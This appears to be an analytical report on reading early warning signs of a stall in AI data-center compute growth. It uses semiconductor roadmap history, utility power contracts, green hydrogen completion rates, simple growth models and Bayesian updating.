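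A promise to pay for unused power is a stronger filter. In 2025 AEP's utility in Ohio began requiring new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had requested, for up to 12 years, whether they used it or not. Requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, so about 17 GW had evidently been requested only because requests were free. Ohio manufacturers complained that even the reduced forecast was inflated.

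AEP Texas asks for proof of financing, money for construction in advance, control of the site and a list of the customer's overlapping requests elsewhere. The list is especially useful because few other documents reveal duplicate requests. A letter from a utility officer is weaker evidence because the utility earns a return on the lines it builds.

Even a good contract leaves the date and the amount of power uncertain. AEP says the timing of its 41 GW depends on whether enough generation is available. ERCOT's decision to count contracts at 100 percent made sense for designing lines, which must carry whatever a customer is entitled to draw. A forecaster would still apply the 49.8 percent, because that figure comes from data centers that had already switched on.

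## How to read a roadmap for signs of a stall

The semiconductor roadmap gave a roughly correct warning, with a date, for only two of the eight stalls below. A warning counts only if it named the trend that ended, so the 2001 edition's general warning about power does not count as a warning about clock speed.

| Trend | When it stalled | Verdict | Years of warning | Sign visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
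| Supply voltage | About 2004 | Missed | 0 | The 2001 edition had already relaxed the lowest target |
| Clock speed | About 2004 | Missed | 0 | Planned power was 25 times what packages allowed |
| Gate length | About 2005 | Missed | 0 | The gate schedule had moved years ahead of the new insulator |
| Cost per transistor | About 2012 | Missed | 0 | Double patterning doubled the cost of a critical layer |
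| DRAM cell size | After 2013 | Masked | 0 | None until the 2017 table listed the 2013 sizes three years later |
| Flat flash memory | About 2016 | Foreseen | 3 | Costs were approaching an unaffordable level |
| SRAM cell size | About 2020 | Missed | 0 | A formula tied the row to half-pitch |
| Gate pitch | About 2022 | Foreseen | 5 | Contacts would no longer fit between the gates |
| Density | Not at the "wall" of 2003–2005 | False alarm | | Half-pitch targets were moving earlier |

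Two out of eight is 25 percent, but with so few cases the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 percent. Even that range assumes the cases are independent, which they are not, because the voltage stall caused much of the clock stall.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. Most of these trends are in the table because they stalled, and a sign is easy to find once the outcome is known. Many rows that kept improving had warnings too. The foreword to the 2001 ITRS says that red areas were, in most cases, within five years' reach. Robert Doering told Design & Reuse that year that the industry had solved a few of the red problems from 1999, but that most remained and some had moved out by a year or more. The 2007 ITRS called the flat flash cell "unscalable beyond 22 nm", and manufacturers then took it to about 15 nm.

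The record shows that hundreds of well-informed experts can miss a stall three years away, and that they can also predict one that doesn't happen, but it can't show how often they make either mistake.

### Why missed dates alone do not show a stall

Let A(t) be the total capacity that developers have promised to have running by time t. If it grows at a constant rate g, then

A(t) = A₀e^(gt)

Suppose developers build only a share f of this, and build it d years late. The capacity actually running is

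B(t) = f × A(t − d) = f × e^(−gd) × A₀e^(gt)

Since f and e^(−gd) are constants, built capacity is smaller than promised capacity but grows at the same rate g. Developers could therefore miss every announced date without slowing growth.

Growth slows if the delay keeps lengthening or the share keeps falling. If the delay d grows by s years every year, so that d = d₀ + st, the growth rate drops from g to g(1 − s). If the share f shrinks at a rate h, the growth rate drops to g − h.

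Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's largest AI data center has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, so g is the natural logarithm of 3.3, or 1.19. The table assumes that developers have scheduled growth at that rate.

| What happens | Growth per year | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|
| Everything opens on time | 3.3-fold | |
| Developers build half | 3.3-fold | Each level arrives one doubling time late, about 7 months |
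| Everything opens a year late | 3.3-fold | 30% of promised capacity is running on any date |
| The share built falls by a tenth each year | 3.0-fold | The gap keeps widening |
| The delay lengthens by 3 months each year | 2.45-fold | The gap keeps widening |
| The delay lengthens by 6 months each year | 1.8-fold | The gap keeps widening |
| The delay lengthens by 12 months each year | None | Capacity stays where it is |

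When promised capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a steady one-year delay produces a completion rate of about 30 percent, so a low rate is not by itself a sign of a stall. Changes in the rate are more informative. Growth in built capacity equals growth in promised capacity multiplied by the new completion rate and divided by the old one. For example, if promises grow 3.3-fold while the completion rate falls from 60 to 45 percent, built capacity grows about 2.5-fold.

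A slowdown of this size would be hard to see in Epoch AI's data, because the trend line is based on ten observations. When the group reran its analysis 1,000 times with random errors added, the middle 90 percent of growth estimates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Growth of 2.45-fold is within that range, so the delay could lengthen by three months a year for some time before anyone could be sure.

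The formulas also assume that promises keep growing at rate g. If developers start promising less, construction under older plans will continue for a while, so announcements will drop before openings do.

### A lull already on the calendar

The record for the largest data center was due to stop rising in the middle of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 accelerators in July. The next clear record, 2.0 million at a Google site called Goodnight, is due in October 2027. On the old trend, the record would have grown more than fourfold in those 15 months. Someone who watched only this record could easily conclude in the summer of 2027 that growth had stopped.

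Epoch AI expects a return to the trend around the end of 2027, when a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is due to reach 3.5 million. Meta's Hyperion should follow with 3.7 million in January 2028, barely inside the 90 percent range around the trend line, which runs from 3.6 to 7.6 million for that month. If Hyperion opened three months late, the bottom of the range would have risen to 4.7 million, well above Hyperion's total. Epoch AI gives only 80 percent odds that a record-setting site opens within three months of its estimated date, so an ordinary delay could make a lull look like a stall.

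A single site is also a narrow measure. Three other campuses were due to reach about 1 million H100 equivalents by the end of November 2026, so total capacity could keep growing quickly even if the record did not rise. The database covers only about 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Hydrogen plants as a base rate

Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, shows how low a completion rate can be while an industry keeps growing. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects worldwide that were due to open in 2023. In 2021, developers had announced 4.3 GW for 2023. They cut this to 2.6 GW in 2022 and 1.0 GW in 2023, and only 0.3 GW, or 7 percent of the original figure, opened on time. The rate for 2022 was 6 percent.

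Total capacity still rose by almost half, from 0.62 GW in 2022 to 0.92 GW in 2023. The original announcements had implied 2.8 GW in 2022 and 7.1 GW in 2023, a 2.5-fold increase. Actual capacity fell from 22 to 13 percent of what developers had promised, which accounts for the whole difference between promised and actual growth.

A final investment decision was only a weak sign that a project would open on time. No project that lacked one when announced in 2021 or 2022 opened on time in 2023. Among projects announced in 2022 that had one or were already under construction, only about 8 percent of the capacity was on schedule. Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest that disruption from COVID-19, Europe's energy crisis and rising interest rates may have made both years unusually bad.

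For data centers, 7 percent is better treated as a minimum than as a forecast. Many hydrogen developers had no customers and were waiting for subsidies, whereas estimates of on-time completion for data centers mostly fall between 50 and 75 percent. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that complex, custom-built plants such as those for carbon capture also fail at such rates, while solar and wind projects, which use standard modules, do not. A data center's racks are standard products, but its grid connection or gas pipeline may be custom-built, and those custom parts have caused some of the longest delays.

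### Longer slips and missing rows

The ITRS repeatedly postponed both a supply voltage of 0.6 V and EUV lithography. Voltage had stalled, but EUV eventually reached production, and density grew in the meantime.

The difference was that chip makers had a substitute for EUV, since they could print a layer in several steps with the older light, but had nothing comparable for voltage. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out that both the 1995 and 2003 editions of Jan Rabaey's standard textbook, *Digital Integrated Circuits*, said of the power problem that "there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner". A growing delay is therefore a much stronger sign of a stall when there is no substitute. The late parts of Nvidia's roadmap, such as 800-volt power and optical links, do have substitutes, though worse ones. It also helps to check whether engineers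 are closing the technical gap, as they were with EUV even while its date kept slipping.

A roadmap can also move a predicted limit closer, but this is a weaker sign of a stall than it seems. The 2013 ITRS placed the fundamental limits of flat scaling around 2028. Four years later, its successor forecast that pitches would stop shrinking in 2024, and gate pitch nearly stopped shrinking in about 2022. But the Red Brick Wall had also moved closer, from 2005 to 2003, and density kept growing past both dates.

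Sometimes an item disappears from the schedule. Lithography with 157 nm light disappeared, but this did not reduce density because immersion lithography had replaced it. Similarly, OpenAI dropped its expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft took over the buildings.

Nothing replaced 450 mm wafers, and the roadmap's date for them was slow to reflect the trouble. STRJ (2008), a presentation by the Japanese committee that worked on the ITRS, shows that the 2007 edition kept 2012 in its tables even though the committee was still arguing about the date and planned to write "2012 to 2015" in the text. People leaving the project were a better sign. Jones heard at a lithography conference that Intel had taken all its resources off 450 mm work and that volume production had moved to 2023 (*450mm Delayed and Other SPIE News*, 2014). The chip makers' joint program lasted almost three more years before quietly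 closing at the end of 2016 (McGrath, *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon*, 2017).

### Changed measures

A new measure deserves suspicion when it replaces one whose progress has begun to slow. Node names are the obvious example, since the numbers in them kept shrinking by 30 percent a step after half-pitch had fallen behind. Clock speed is a less clear case, because later editions of the ITRS changed how they measured it while also cutting its projected growth, which makes them hard to compare with earlier editions.

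Publishers can hide a slowdown by choosing which trend to emphasize, even if they don't change any definitions. IRDS (2021) titled one chart "Scaling progressing unabated with EUV technology" and used another chart's title to report that metal pitch had beaten expectations. SRAM cells had just stopped shrinking, and gate pitch nearly stopped about a year later. The titles may have been correct about wire spacing, but they would not have helped a designer who needed more memory on a chip.

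Many changes of measure are legitimate, such as the 2001 edition's separate rows for printed and physical gate length. A changed measure is therefore weak evidence of a stall by itself, and the best response is to recalculate the old one. Epoch AI does this for data centers by converting every chip to H100 equivalents at 8-bit precision without sparsity, so a company can't raise its total by quoting 4-bit speeds. If a publisher also stops releasing the figures needed for the old measure, the change is harder to excuse.

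### Schedules that cannot all be met

The best signs of a stall in the chip record were contradictions between rows of the same edition. In the 2001 edition, the clock targets needed far more power than the packages could handle. In the 2013 edition, the fins planned for 2023 were too wide for their gates. Anyone could have found either contradiction by applying a formula to the tables.

AI plans are scattered across companies, so the contradictions are usually between documents. A data center needs a building, power and chips, and the scarcest of these limits how much capacity can open. By July 2026, SynMax had counted just under 35 GW of US projects that had cleared land since April 2025, and considered this effectively the entire pipeline for 2025 to 2027. SynMax expects 14 to 16 GW to open in 2026, which leaves at most 21 GW for 2027, but Goldman Sachs expects about 36 GW that year. Both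 can be right only if SynMax has missed a lot of construction or developers clear land and finish buildings in little more than a year.

When forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. London Economics found that US data-center forecasts would require nearly all the world's new AI chips, but part of the error was in the estimate of chip supply.

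The 2001 contradiction was more serious than a chip shortage because better packages could remove somewhat more heat, but not 25 times more. Chip supply can grow, although a new factory takes years. Before treating a shortage as a sign of a stall, a reader should find out how long it would take to relieve and whether anyone has paid for that work.

### Evidence on the ground

Satellite images and permits are the hardest evidence for a company to explain away. If images show that a site is still a bare field in July, that is very strong evidence that it won't open in December.

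A finished building is weaker evidence of success. It may lack power, cooling or chips, which are hard or impossible to see from above. In 2014 Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona was an empty shell that would have looked like new capacity from above. Jones mentions it among the reasons for Intel's retreat from 450 mm wafers.

Physical evidence also covers only the next year or two. A campus due in 2030 may reasonably be a field today, so its absence from an image doesn't indicate whether there will be a stall in 2030. An image can't show that a customer is about to cancel, either. The chip roadmaps, by contrast, looked 15 years ahead, but many of their later entries described things that nobody had started to build.

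### How far one warning should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a warning with what a reader already believed:

odds of a stall after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if a stall is coming / chance of the warning if growth will continue)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a warning is equally common in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

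The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose a reader initially estimates a 10 percent chance that a trend will stall within three years, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Warning | How often it precedes a stall | How often it appears when growth continues | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a stall after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red cell within five years | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10% |
| A milestone slips by a year | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
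| Two requirements conflict and nobody has a substitute | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |

In this example, the red cell precedes almost every stall, but it is useless as a warning because it also appears in almost every case without a stall. A slipped milestone doubles the odds of a stall from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10 to 18 percent. That increase is worth taking seriously, but growth is still more likely to continue than to stall. The last warning misses half of all stalls, but it is the most informative of the three because it seldom appears when no stall follows.

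A schedule with no slipped milestones is also evidence, though weak, that a trend will continue. If milestones stay on schedule before 40 percent of stalls, compared with 70 percent of the time when a trend continues, then seeing no slip lowers the chance of a stall from 10 to 6 percent.

The reader's starting estimate matters as much as the warning. A reader who began with a 30 percent chance of a stall would reach 46 percent after the same slipped milestone. Two slips would raise the original 10 percent to 31 percent, but only if they were independent. A dozen news articles repeating one SemiAnalysis report about Nvidia's optical links are not independent, so they count as one warning.

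Nobody can fill in the third column from the chip record, because that requires counting the warnings in every row that kept improving. Data-center lists are more helpful. About 28 percent of US projects have historically opened late while total capacity kept growing, so one late project is almost no evidence of a stall.

### Why AI could keep improving

Processors became more useful after 2004 even though clock speeds had stopped rising, because designers put several cores on each chip. AI could likewise improve for some time after growth in computing capacity slows.

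A pause in the growth of the largest site need not limit the largest training run. Epoch AI notes that a company can link several campuses into one training cluster, which is uncommon, though companies have already done it on a smaller scale.

Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much computing each year. If developers' capacity also grew 3.3-fold a year, their effective computing, which combines both gains, would grow about 9-fold. It would still grow 7-fold if capacity growth slowed to 2.45-fold, and 2.8-fold if capacity stopped growing.

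The last figure is probably too optimistic for a long stall. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, and the pace may have changed since 2023. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would eventually slow the search for better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gain came from changes that help more as models get larger, so developers would lose part of that benefit if they could no longer increase the size of their training runs.
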